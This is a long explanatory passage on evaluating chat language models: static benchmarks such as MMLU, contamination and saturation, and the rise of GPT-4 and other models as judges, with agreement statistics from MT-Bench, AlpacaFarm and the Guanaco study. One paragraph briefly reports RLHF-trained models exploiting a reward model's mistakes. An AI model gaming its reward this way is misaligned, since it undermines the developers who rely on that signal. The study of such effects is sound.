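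Most static benchmarks also stop after a single turn, which is why LLaMA could look as good as Vicuna on the Federal Reserve question. Some benchmarks did have several turns, such as CoQA, a set of conversations about short passages, but Zheng and colleagues considered their questions too simple and too similar to challenge the new chat models. It is less clear that a model needs multi-turn training data to do well in conversation. On MT-Bench, where half of the grades are for second turns, the Vicuna trained only on first turns scored 6.04 and the one trained on full conversations scored 6.00.

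LMSYS mentioned contamination in Vicuna's announcement. A benchmark is contaminated when its questions, or very similar ones, appear in a model's training data, so that the model may remember the answers. MMLU is vulnerable because its questions came from public websites. Contamination is a serious problem, but it can't explain why LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B had such similar MMLU scores. Vicuna started from LLaMA's parameters, so both had seen the same pretraining text. If ShareGPT also contained MMLU questions, they would have raised Vicuna's score and widened the gap.

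LMSYS also complained that some evaluation sets had become too easy. Alpaca's developers had compared answers to the Self-Instruct test questions, but by March 2023 the best chatbots answered these so well that people struggled to see a difference between their answers. MMLU didn't have that problem yet, since LLaMA-13B still got more than half the questions wrong.

### A base model without examples

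Part of the gap between LLaMA and Vicuna comes from how people asked the questions. MMLU gives a base model five solved examples that show it what kind of text to write, while someone typing a request into a chat window normally gives it none. Wang, Ivison and colleagues left the original LLaMA models out of their chat test because, they explained, these had little ability to follow instructions "without further prompt engineering".

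A fairer test of the base model's abilities would include a few sample conversations in its prompt. Worked examples had helped GPT-3 against InstructGPT, though raters still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. If LLaMA behaved similarly, sample conversations would have narrowed Vicuna's lead, but Vicuna would still have won most comparisons.

Ni and colleagues provide further evidence that base models already have much of this ability. They built a test by matching questions from the web with the most similar questions in existing benchmarks. They gave base models five examples and asked the chat versions the questions in the usual chat format. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.95, so a stronger base model almost always became a stronger chat model. Ni and colleagues concluded that pretraining may influence people's preferences more than fine-tuning does, though fine-tuning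 mattered more for some smaller models. But their test has fixed answers, so the result is mostly about whether knowledge carries over. A base model and its chat version could get the same score and still give users very different experiences.

Much of the difference users noticed was that fine-tuned models didn't need examples. Few people want to write five sample conversations before asking for a recipe. A benchmark that includes examples in its prompts can't measure this benefit.

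### Correlations across many models

Static benchmarks match users' preferences better when the models differ widely in strength. Researchers usually check the match against Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. They calculate a rank correlation, which is 1 if the benchmark and the votes put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

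*Project MPG* (2024) gives a rank correlation of 0.85 between MMLU and Chatbot Arena. *Auto-Arena* (2024) gives only 0.56, for a set of nine models. Nine is too few for a precise figure, and the choice of models clearly matters. Ni and colleagues calculated the correlation for many other benchmarks, including these:

| Benchmark | Questions | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena |
| --- | --- | --- |
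| GSM8K | grade-school math problems | 0.78 |
| ARC-Easy | easier school science questions | 0.58 |
| MATH | competition math problems | 0.50 |
| BoolQ | yes-or-no questions from Google searches | 0.37 |
| MBPP | short programming tasks | 0.28 |

Broader benchmarks seem to have higher correlations. Of the 13 that Ni and colleagues classed as general, 10 had a correlation above 0.5, compared with only one of the eight that covered a single field, GSM8K. That exception means breadth can't be the whole explanation, and Ni and colleagues suspect that difficulty also plays a part.

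How closely MMLU rankings match MT-Bench rankings depends heavily on the range of models compared. Across the ten models that Zheng and colleagues tested, the rank correlation works out at 0.68. Without GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far ahead on both tests, it falls to 0.38. MMLU scores could easily separate GPT-4 from a model that runs on one graphics processor, but they were much less useful to an academic group that wanted to know which of several LLaMA-based models people would like best.

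Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, make the most optimistic case for static benchmarks. They paid 2,104 people to compare answers from four Llama 2 chat models with answers from GPT-3.5, on more than 11,000 single questions and 2,000 longer conversations. They also ran the four models on 160 benchmarks and benchmark subsets. Most benchmark scores correlated strongly with the human ratings. But ratings on open question answering and on help with language, such as making a sentence friendlier, were uncorrelated with most benchmarks, and safety ratings tended to fall as benchmark scores rose.

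The study included an impressive number of people but only four models. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so an unrelated benchmark would match the human ranking exactly about one time in 24. The models also belonged to one family and differed mainly in size, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and almost any two measures that improve with size will correlate. Most importantly, all four were chat models, so the study provides little evidence about the comparison that caused the trouble in 2023, between a base model and a chat model made from it.

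Within a narrower field, the correlation can disappear. *Copilot Arena* (2025) collected programmers' preferences between code written by ten models. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.1 or less with most of the static coding benchmarks it was compared with, but 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's votes on coding questions. Ten models is again a small sample, but one might have expected static tests to do especially well on code, since programs can check the answers automatically.

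### Saturation and harder tests

MMLU has since become too easy. The largest GPT-3 got 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 got 86.4% in 2023, close to the estimated expert score of 89.8%. By mid-2024, Hugging Face was describing MMLU as saturated because models had reached the human baseline and the scores no longer separated them well. Researchers had also found unanswerable questions and wrong answers in its key. Near the top of the scale, such errors can affect scores more than real differences between models do. Contamination had also spread, with some fine-tuning datasets including GSM8K and TruthfulQA questions.

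Hugging Face replaced all the benchmarks on its leaderboard. One replacement, MMLU-Pro, has ten options per question instead of four, which cuts the score for guessing from 25% to 10%, and more of its questions require reasoning. Another, GPQA, contains science questions that experts wrote to be hard for anyone outside their field. A third, IFEval, is much closer to chat. It tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as using a certain keyword or format, but doesn't measure the quality of the content.

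The new tests still didn't always reflect what users liked about chat models. The chat version of Llama 3 70B scored 4.9 on GPQA, on a scale where guessing scores zero, while its base model scored 19.7. Hugging Face also found that some chat models did considerably worse than their base models on hard math problems, apparently because they wrote too much. A developer who looked only at these scores might have decided that the fine-tuning was a mistake. The leaderboard, which covered more than 11,000 models, is now closed.

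In 2026, MMLU is of little use for comparing leading models, but harder tests with checkable answers remain central to evaluation. They can show that a program runs or that a calculation is correct, which a reader's preference can't. Some developers regularly add new questions that models can't have seen in training. The main difficulty now is writing questions that are both hard enough and worth answering. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers know fairly well how to raise a score, though doing so is expensive, but know much less about creating a meaningful benchmark for the most capable models.

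## How GPT-4 took over from human raters

The groups that released chat models in the spring of 2023 wanted to show that people would like the models, and a multiple-choice score couldn't show that. Within three weeks they had tried three kinds of judge: themselves, GPT-4 and paid crowd workers.

### Student authors and crowd workers

Alpaca's five student authors rated its answers themselves. They used the Self-Instruct test set, which covers everyday tasks such as writing emails and social media posts. For each prompt, they compared Alpaca's answer with text-davinci-003's without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89.

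Alpaca had tied with text-davinci-003, the model that generated its training data. Taori and colleagues were surprised and acknowledged that the test might be too small and too narrow. With 179 comparisons, chance can move a win rate by about 7 points in either direction. Alpaca had also learned to write like text-davinci-003, so the two answers would often look alike even when Alpaca's was factually wrong. It seemed to make things up more often than text-davinci-003. In one example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, which stopped being the capital in 1974.

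The same five students and four colleagues soon ran a larger test in *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues). They paid crowd workers to compare the two models on 805 instructions, and Alpaca won only 40.7% of the time. The instructions also differed from those in the first test, so the change of raters may not explain the whole drop, but the original tie probably made Alpaca look better than it was.

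Koala's developers also paid crowd workers to compare answers, so they at least weren't grading their own model. LMSYS had already published Vicuna's results, with GPT-4 as the judge.

### Vicuna's 80 questions

LMSYS began with eight categories of questions, including roleplay, coding and Fermi problems (rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up). GPT-4 wrote the questions, and the researchers adjusted its instructions until weaker models had difficulty answering them. They chose ten questions per category, and five chatbots answered all 80.

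For each question, the researchers put Vicuna's answer and one opponent's answer into a single prompt. They asked GPT-4 to score each answer out of ten, based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, and to explain the scores. They then added up the scores.

| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna's total as a share of the opponent's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 135% |
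| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

The last row is the source of the claim in the announcement's title that Vicuna had "90%* ChatGPT Quality". In the asterisk's footnote, LMSYS described the test as a "fun and non-scientific evaluation with GPT-4" and called for more rigorous work. LMSYS also reported that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and math, which the test included.

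### Why 92% of the score is not 92% of the ability

GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 36 of the 80 questions (45%) and worse on the other 44. The 45% and the 92% come from the same scores. If ChatGPT had scored 9 on every question and another model 8, that model would have lost all 80 comparisons but still had 89% of ChatGPT's total.

A percentage of this kind only makes sense on a scale with a true zero. For example, 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as warm as 10, because zero degrees doesn't mean no heat. GPT-4's scores have the same problem, since nothing ties a score of zero to a complete lack of ability. LLaMA, which often failed to answer the question at all, still averaged 6.4. Its total was 74% of Vicuna's, even though GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer more than 90% of the time.

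The headline percentage depends on which score counts as zero. Suppose GPT-4 in effect treated 5 as the worst possible score. Subtracting 5 points per question leaves Vicuna with 238 and ChatGPT with 293, so Vicuna's total is now 81% of ChatGPT's, even though the answers and GPT-4's preferences between them haven't changed.

A model's scores also depended on the model it was paired with. Vicuna averaged 8.0 when paired with ChatGPT and 8.8 when paired with Alpaca, presumably with the same answers. GPT-4 apparently graded partly by comparison, which is reasonable when it reads two answers together but makes a total hard to interpret on its own.

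Zheng and colleagues later tried a slightly newer Vicuna-13B as a judge, which had to give its verdicts in a fixed format. It failed to follow the format between 22.5% and 78.8% of the time, depending on the prompt. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, failed at most 3.8% of the time. The "90%" figure therefore did not mean that Vicuna could do nine-tenths of what ChatGPT could do.

GPT-4 preferred Vicuna to LLaMA and Alpaca on more than 90% of 80 questions. That share is far too large to be luck, though it could still reflect GPT-4's tastes. The evidence from the comparison with ChatGPT was much weaker, since a result of 45% on so few questions has a margin of error of about 11 points.

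### Earlier uses of models as raters

Researchers who study text generation had already begun using language models as raters. *GPTScore*, from February 2023, scored a text by the probability a language model assigned to it. *G-Eval*, by Liu, Iter and colleagues, appeared in the same month as Vicuna and had GPT-4 turn a set of criteria into evaluation steps, then fill in a form with scores. In May, Chiang and Lee gave large language models the same instructions and questions as human raters to test whether the models could be an alternative to human evaluation.

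LMSYS added a direct comparison between its own chatbot and famous commercial ones, with results that seemed easy for anyone to understand.

### What people and models cost

Zheng and colleagues paid human raters $20 to judge 20 MT-Bench questions. They estimated this at about $35 an hour, so a rater spent less than two minutes on each question, comparing two conversations of two turns each. At a dollar per question, having one person judge all 80 questions cost $80 for a single pair of models. Six models make 15 pairs, which would cost $1,200 with only one rater per comparison. Lambert estimated that an LLM judge could score all six models for about $3.

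Dubois and colleagues give the most direct price comparison. A thousand comparisons cost $300 with crowd workers, who earned a median of $21 an hour, and $12 with LLM judges. Evaluating one model on all 805 instructions therefore cost $242 with crowd workers and about $10 with LLM judges. The LLM judges also took hours instead of days, which matters to a developer who wants to test a new version every evening.

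Prices have since fallen further. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) lists GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, at $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If a comparison takes 1,500 input tokens and 200 output tokens, 1,000 comparisons cost about $6.75. With gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, they cost about 35 cents. These estimates assume the judge doesn't write out long reasoning before giving its verdict, which would cost more.

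Finding good raters was also difficult. Someone who can't program can see that an answer is neatly laid out but can't tell whether its code will run. Dubois and colleagues gave 34 crowd workers a 25-question test and kept only the 16 who agreed with the authors more than 70% of the time. Zheng and colleagues mostly used graduate students, whom they considered more skilled than average crowd workers, but still let them skip up to five questions and showed them reference solutions for some of the math and reasoning problems.

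This was a good reason to look for an alternative to crowd workers, but a weaker reason to choose GPT-4, because LMSYS had doubts about how well GPT-4 judged code and math.

GPT-4 had a clearer advantage in repeatability. Another laboratory could send the same answers to the same version of the model with the same prompt and expect similar verdicts. Human studies are harder to repeat, partly because researchers often describe them poorly. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers that used people to evaluate long texts. Of 20 details that would help someone reproduce the evaluation, such as the raters' instructions and pay, the median paper reported seven. Where papers gave the number of raters, the median was three. GPT-4 often replaced a few people working from unpublished instructions, a much lower standard than the ideal human study.

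### AlpacaFarm's simulated raters

Dubois and colleagues also used LLM judges in place of people to provide the training feedback in RLHF. They built 13 simulated raters from several OpenAI models and different prompts. The pool agreed with the majority vote of three human raters 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a fourth human.

To test whether experiments with simulated raters would lead to the same conclusions as experiments with people, they trained models with several methods and evaluated them, once using simulated raters for both steps and once using people. The two rankings, which also included some existing models that they only evaluated, had a correlation of 0.98. A full experiment cost about $70 with simulated raters and $3,150 with people.

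The win rates were less reliable than the ranking. GPT-4's answers beat text-davinci-003's in 79.0% of comparisons judged by simulated raters, but in only 69.8% of those judged by people. For ChatGPT's answers, the figures were 61.4% and 52.9%. A researcher could rely on the simulation to identify the better of two quite different models, but not to measure how much better it was.

The simulation also showed that a judge can be too consistent. Dubois and colleagues found single prompts that agreed with people slightly more often than the pool did, but experiments that used only one GPT-4 prompt gave a misleading result about training.

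With human feedback, the trained model's win rate rose and then fell as the model began to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The win rate never fell with feedback from the single GPT-4 prompt, so a researcher would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer.

Dubois and colleagues think the difference comes from human inconsistency. People disagree with each other and with themselves, so a reward model trained on their choices has more mistakes to exploit. To imitate this inconsistency and reproduce the fall, they used the whole pool of simulated raters and reversed a random quarter of its verdicts. The random reversals accounted for most of the effect.

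### The spread of LLM judges

In June 2023, Zheng and colleagues cited ten other works that had tried LLM judges, including *QLoRA* and *AlpacaFarm*. The papers on WizardLM and Orca, two open models of that year, reported GPT-4's scores as percentages of ChatGPT's, as LMSYS had. That autumn, Hugging Face used MT-Bench to evaluate Zephyr, a model it had trained on GPT-4's ratings of other models' answers, so GPT-4's preferences affected both how Zephyr wrote and how well it scored.

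By early 2024, some evaluation software could use either people or models as raters. In Stanford CRFM's *HELM Instruct* (2024), either could score answers from 1 to 5 on criteria such as conciseness. Stanford CRFM compared GPT-4 and Claude as raters with crowd workers from two companies.

In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract information from 14,171 papers from four language research conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among the 3,334 papers on generating open-ended text, fewer than 1% used LLM judges before 2023, but 46% did in 2025. The share using human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. The extraction seems accurate enough for this purpose, as it matched human readers 95% of the time on whether a paper used an LLM judge.

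By 2025, LLM judges were more common than human raters in these papers, but they hadn't simply replaced them. After adjusting for year, task and conference, Yang and colleagues found that papers with an LLM judge were 28% more likely than other papers to include human evaluation. Perhaps researchers who evaluate carefully use both. In question answering, however, human evaluation dropped sharply as LLM judges spread, while translation research hardly used LLM judges until 2025.

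Counts by Mei and colleagues also show that at ACL, a leading conference in the field, the number of papers on long texts that used human raters rose from 192 in 2023 to 351 in 2025. Their share fell from 66% to 44% because the total number of papers on long texts grew faster, from 289 to 806.

Some of those people now check the LLM judge instead. Yang and colleagues found such a check in only 16% of the papers from 2025, roughly a third of those that used an LLM judge. The other two-thirds relied on outside evidence that LLM judges agree with people, and that evidence often came from different tasks or judges.

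### One company's models in every role

OpenAI's models were used in nearly every step of Vicuna's development and evaluation. ChatGPT wrote the answers that Vicuna was trained on and was also the standard for judging its performance. GPT-4 wrote the test questions and graded the responses to them.

Vicuna had learned to write like ChatGPT, and its judge, GPT-4, came from the same company as ChatGPT, so a high score is ambiguous. GPT-4 may have rated Vicuna's answers highly because they were good, or because they resembled the answers OpenAI's models tend to give. The second possibility is a real concern because Dubois and colleagues found that their simulated raters preferred answers from the same model as the rater.

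Zheng and colleagues reasonably argue that because developers often train models like GPT-4 on human preferences, the models' ratings should already be close to people's. If users like the way ChatGPT writes, a good judge should rate that style highly. But the preferences came from raters OpenAI hired, and outsiders can't inspect how OpenAI used them in training. A group that optimizes its model for high scores from GPT-4 also accepts OpenAI's decisions about what a good answer looks like.

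The method also works best when the judge is much stronger than the models it grades, which Dubois and colleagues list among their assumptions. This assumption was safe in 2023 for a university group with a 7-billion-parameter model, but the developer of the strongest available model has no stronger judge to use.

### When the judge changes

Zheng and colleagues warned that their example verdicts came from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and might not be fully reproducible with later versions. A company can replace or withdraw a model at any time, and researchers who relied on it to evaluate other models can then no longer use the same judge.

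*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how much this matters by having 12 models grade 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions, and in every pair the newer version was noticeably harsher or more lenient, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A school that changed versions between two years could mistake a difference of that size for a change in its students' writing.

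One judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, graded all the Portuguese essays, but the provider then classed it as a legacy model and cut off access before it could grade the English set.

The usual check, correlation with human scores, would not reveal a shift in harshness. All 12 judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 on the Portuguese essays, yet the harshest and the most lenient were 219 points apart. Sunkavalli recommends keeping a fixed set of essays and regrading them with each new version. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five changes.

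These were essays rather than chatbot answers, but the problem probably affects any test in which a model scores each answer without comparing it to another. Zheng and colleagues expected a new judge to change such scores more than it would change pairwise verdicts. An MT-Bench score from 2023 therefore can't be compared with one from a newer judge unless the newer judge also grades the old answers.

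A judge with downloadable weights avoids this problem, because nobody can withdraw a copy that researchers already have. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna-13B on 20,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, which solved its trouble with the output format. With ties left out, it then agreed with people nearly as often as GPT-4 did. Other groups trained open judges on verdicts from OpenAI's models, using GPT-3.5 for PandaLM and GPT-4 for JudgeLM. Those judges may have picked up the biases of the models they learned from.

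For some tasks, the choice of judge makes little difference. *MCPVerse* (2025), a test of how well models use software tools, used the open model QwQ-32B as its main judge and GPT-4o as a check. The two judges' scores differed slightly, but their overall rankings were consistent. Tool use often has a definite right result, so this agreement is weaker evidence about judging poems or advice.

Researchers now use a much wider range of judge models than in 2023. Yang and colleagues found 37 different judge model names in papers from the 2023 EMNLP conference and 341 in papers from the 2025 conference, though some names refer to versions of the same model.

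## MT-Bench and how often GPT-4 agrees with people

When LMSYS published GPT-4's verdicts on Vicuna, nobody knew how often people would agree with them. Zheng and colleagues tested this in June 2023, in a paper that grew out of the Vicuna announcement. They wrote a harder set of questions, MT-Bench, and had both GPT-4 and 58 people judge the same answers.

### Eight categories of two-turn questions

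MT-Bench has ten questions in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction (pulling facts out of a text), reasoning, math, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. Zheng and colleagues wrote the questions by hand, whereas GPT-4 wrote the 80 questions for Vicuna's announcement.

Every question has a second turn that follows up on the first. One asks for a travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. To do well, a model has to keep the content of its first answer while following the new rule.

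The gaps between models vary widely by category. Vicuna-13B's average win rate against the other models was 47.5% on the humanities questions, not far behind GPT-3.5's 53.8%. On math it was 18.0%, compared with 63.8% for GPT-3.5.

### How GPT-4 grades the answers

For pairwise comparisons, GPT-4 is prompted to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the order and length of the answers. GPT-4 writes a short explanation before its verdict. Because GPT-4 has a position bias, Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the answers swapped. An answer won only if GPT-4 preferred it both times, and any other result counted as a tie.

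When GPT-4 grades a single answer, it gives a score from 1 to 10, again after a short explanation. A model's MT-Bench score is the average of 160 of these scores, one for each of the two turns in 80 questions. Each category supplies 20 of these scores, so a model that improved by four points on every math answer would gain only half a point overall.

GPT-4 can also score each answer separately, with the higher score winning and equal scores counting as a tie. On first turns, this method and pairwise comparison gave the same winner 97% of the time when neither gave a tie. Agreement fell to 70% with ties included, partly because separate scoring produced more ties. Separate scoring is cheaper but can miss small differences.

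To judge a second turn, GPT-4 has to see the whole conversation. Zheng and colleagues first put the two turns in separate prompts, and GPT-4 confused which model had written what. In one example, a user asked for five ways to turn famous artworks into interactive experiences for children, then for a concrete plan for the second idea. One model's second idea was about Dalí's *The Persistence of Memory*, and it correctly wrote a plan for that. GPT-4 thought that model's second idea was about the *Mona Lisa*, which was actually the other model's, and chose the other model as the winner. Putting both full conversations in one prompt made such mistakes much less common.

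### The 58 raters

Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1 (an early Anthropic model), Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. Six models make 15 pairs, which gives 2,400 possible comparisons across the 80 two-turn questions. The raters were mostly graduate students from more than ten universities. Each judged at least 20 randomly chosen questions, and together they cast about 3,000 votes.

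In *Rating Roulette*, a reanalysis of several sets of ratings, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found only 761 comparisons with votes from two or more people. The figures for agreement between people are therefore based on far fewer votes than the total.

Raters saw the answers without the models' names and got nearly the same instructions as GPT-4, plus a request to use the tie button sparingly. If their vote differed from GPT-4's verdict, they then saw GPT-4's explanation. Raters called the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 could help people judge better. It probably can when it points out something they missed, but a fluent explanation of a wrong verdict might also have changed some votes, and the study had no control in which raters were deliberately shown such explanations.

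### Agreement with and without ties

Zheng and colleagues define the agreement rate as the probability that two randomly chosen judges, one of each kind, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. They calculated it in two ways. The first includes ties as a third possible verdict, counting GPT-4's order-dependent verdicts as ties. The second includes only the comparisons in which both judges picked a winner. These are the results for first turns:

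| Judges | Agreement with ties | Comparisons | Agreement without ties | Comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 1,343 | 85% | 859 |
| Two people | 63% | 721 | 81% | 479 |
| Two random judges | 33% | | 50% | |

The paper's headline claim, that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time, is based on the definition of agreement that excludes ties. This leaves out 484 of the 1,343 comparisons (36%), all of them cases where GPT-4, the person or both did not pick a clear winner. The remaining comparisons are therefore probably easier.

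The two definitions together give a rough idea of how GPT-4 and the raters disagreed. They picked opposite winners in about 130 of the 1,343 comparisons, or 10%. In another 24%, one picked a winner and the other called a tie, so most of the disagreement was about whether either answer was better. Two people picked opposite winners about 13% of the time.

Leaving out ties can make a poor judge look good. Claude-v1 agreed with people 85% of the time under this definition, the same as GPT-4, but it picked a winner far less often, so only 648 of its 1,341 comparisons counted. With ties included, its agreement rate was 54%.

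GPT-4's small lead over human raters also depended on the turn. On second turns, with ties included, it agreed with people 66% of the time, while people agreed with each other 67% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with a sample of votes from Chatbot Arena at similar rates, 64% with ties and 87% without.

### Why agreement between people looks low

GPT-4 can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues explain this with an example in which three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, so the human agreement rate is one in three. If GPT-4 votes A, it agrees with two of the three people. A judge that always sided with the majority would therefore exceed the human agreement rate without being any better than the two people who voted A.

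The researchers therefore also compared GPT-4 with the majority vote. GPT-4 matched the majority 67% of the time with ties and 85% without, while individual people matched it 81% and 90% of the time. However, the human figures are too high for a fair comparison, because each person's own vote helps determine the majority. If only one person voted on a question, that person would match the majority every time.

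A fairer test measures how often the judge and a person each agree with a group that includes neither of them. Dubois and colleagues had done something close to this in AlpacaFarm, where the simulated raters matched the majority of three people almost as often as a fourth person did. That result is better evidence than the comparison of 85% with 81% that an LLM judge can replace one more crowd worker.

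Questions that divide people can make even a useless judge look good. If two people pick opposite winners, their agreement is zero, but a judge that picks at random will always agree with one of them. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, recommend reporting results separately for questions on which people agree and questions on which they don't. They tried this with Claude 3 Sonnet on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with five human labels per item. Overall, the model matched the human majority about as well as people matched each other, but it disagreed with people on 11% of the items they had labeled unanimously.

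People necessarily score 100% on items chosen because they all agreed, so these items don't allow a fair comparison between the judge and an individual person, but they do reveal the judge's clearest mistakes. Elangovan and colleagues also looked at MT-Bench questions with at least three votes. When the models were Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 agreed with only 8 of the 14 unanimous verdicts. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it agreed with 10 of 11. These samples are too small for firm conclusions about either pair, but they show that the overall 85% may be a poor guide to agreement on a particular pair of models.

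### Similar models are harder to judge

Zheng and colleagues also calculated how often GPT-4 agreed with people for each pair of models, leaving out ties. Agreement rose from about 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for models with very different ones. Almost anyone would prefer GPT-4's answers to LLaMA's, so including both models in a study raises the average agreement.

Developers usually want to compare two similar models, such as this week's version and last week's. For them, the 70% figure is more relevant than the 85% figure, and random guessing would give 50%.

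A judge that is often wrong about individual answers can still rank two models correctly if its mistakes don't favor either one. Suppose people prefer model A on 60 of 100 questions and model B on 40, and the judge disagrees with them on 30. If people preferred A on 18 of those 30 and B on 12, the judge gives A 54 wins and still ranks it first. If the split is 24 and 6, A gets only 42 wins and B ranks first. The agreement rate is 70% in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the ranking is right.

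### Guanaco's two rankings

Dettmers and colleagues found much weaker agreement that same spring. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, to compare eight models' answers to the 80 single-turn questions from Vicuna's announcement. Three workers judged each comparison and could declare a tie. GPT-4 compared the same models, and the researchers calculated Elo ratings from each set of verdicts.

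| Model | Human Elo | Human rank | GPT-4 Elo | GPT-4 rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 1176 | 1 | 1348 | 1 |
| Guanaco-65B | 1023 | 2 | 1022 | 2 |
| Guanaco-7B | 1010 | 3 | 879 | 8 |
| Guanaco-33B | 1009 | 4 | 992 | 3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 984 | 5 | 974 | 4 |
| Guanaco-13B | 975 | 6 | 913 | 6 |
| ChatGPT | 916 | 7 | 966 | 5 |
| Bard | 909 | 8 | 902 | 7 |

Dettmers and colleagues reported a rank correlation of 0.55 between people's ranking of the models and GPT-4's, although the ranks in the table give 0.62. Most of the disagreement comes from Guanaco-7B, the smallest Guanaco model, which people ranked third and GPT-4 ranked last. Without it, the correlation is 0.96.

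The human ratings predict that Guanaco-7B would beat ChatGPT 63% of the time, while GPT-4's ratings predict 38%. A developer deciding whether a 7-billion-parameter model was good enough would get opposite answers from the two judges.

GPT-4 may have been right that GPT-3.5 was more capable than Guanaco-7B. Guanaco-7B scored 36.6% on MMLU, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5 in Zheng and colleagues' tests, and crowd workers may have missed factual errors in its answers. But GPT-4 was supposed to predict what people would prefer, and its prediction for Guanaco-7B was poor. Guanaco-7B's third place in the human ranking is also uncertain, because only 35 Elo points separate third from sixth, which means the third-place model would be expected to beat the sixth only 55% of the time.

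### Agreement beyond chance

For individual answers, Dettmers and colleagues used kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often the judges use each verdict. Haldar and Hockenmaier give the example of two raters who both use one label 95% of the time and another 5%. They would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

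Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.25 between GPT-4 and the majority of the three crowd workers, and 0.42 among the workers themselves. The workers agreed less when both models were strong. The researchers themselves also compared answers from ChatGPT and Guanaco-65B, and disagreed with one another on many of them.

These values look far worse than 85% and 81% partly because they use a different scale. If A, B and tie were equally common, chance agreement would be 33%. A kappa of 0.25 would then mean that the judges agreed on 50% of questions, and 0.42 would mean 61%. The crowd workers' 61% is close to the 63% that Zheng and colleagues found among graduate students with ties included, but GPT-4's 50% is still well below its 66% on MT-Bench.

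Haldar and Hockenmaier measured agreement on MT-Bench with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. They set it to treat a tie against a win as a smaller disagreement than two opposite wins.

| Study and measure | Among people | Between GPT-4 and people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench, Krippendorff's alpha | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Guanaco study, Fleiss' kappa | 0.42 | 0.25 |

After the correction, people in both studies agree with each other more than they agree with GPT-4. The measures aren't identical, but the results now look much more compatible.

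The choice of models probably explains much of what remains. Zheng and colleagues included LLaMA-13B, whose win rate was no higher than about 15% in any category, so many of their comparisons were easy to judge. In the Guanaco study, the human ratings of the seven models other than GPT-4 lay within 114 Elo points, so the best of them would be expected to beat the worst only 66% of the time. The raters also differed, and crowd workers may notice different things from graduate students.

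Both studies can therefore be right. GPT-4 usually agreed with people about which models were much better, but it was less reliable when judging individual answers from similar models, and it could rank a particular model far from where people ranked it.

### Current judges and experts

The question remains open even with stronger models. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on three sets of human ratings from software engineering. For a human baseline, they compared each rater's scores with the median score of the other raters. The table shows some of the results, measured with Krippendorff's alpha. A commit message is a programmer's note describing a change to code.

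| What the raters scored | One person | Best judge in the original study | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How well a commit message describes the change | 0.65 | 0.41 (GPT-4) | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| How well it explains the reason | 0.78 | 0.75 (GPT-4) | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| How readable a piece of code is | 0.40 | 0.28 (Mistral Large) | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

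In the second row, GPT-4 seemed to do better than people, scoring 0.75 against the raters' ordinary agreement of 0.69 with each other. The human figure was lower mostly because people were compared with individual raters while GPT-4 was compared with the median, the same problem as with the three voters. With the fairer baseline, a person scored 0.78, so GPT-4 no longer had a lead.

The newer models beat the original judges on the first measure but did worse on the other two, so using a stronger model did not automatically improve the judging. He and colleagues used the original studies' prompts unchanged, which may have put the newer models at a disadvantage. The tasks were also narrow and technical, so the results may not carry over to ordinary chat.

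*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) more closely matches MT-Bench's pairwise comparisons. In this study, 149 physicians compared answers to questions in their own specialties. The answers came from the same three general models and from OpenEvidence, a specialized clinical tool. The three general models then judged the same pairs without knowing which system had written each answer.

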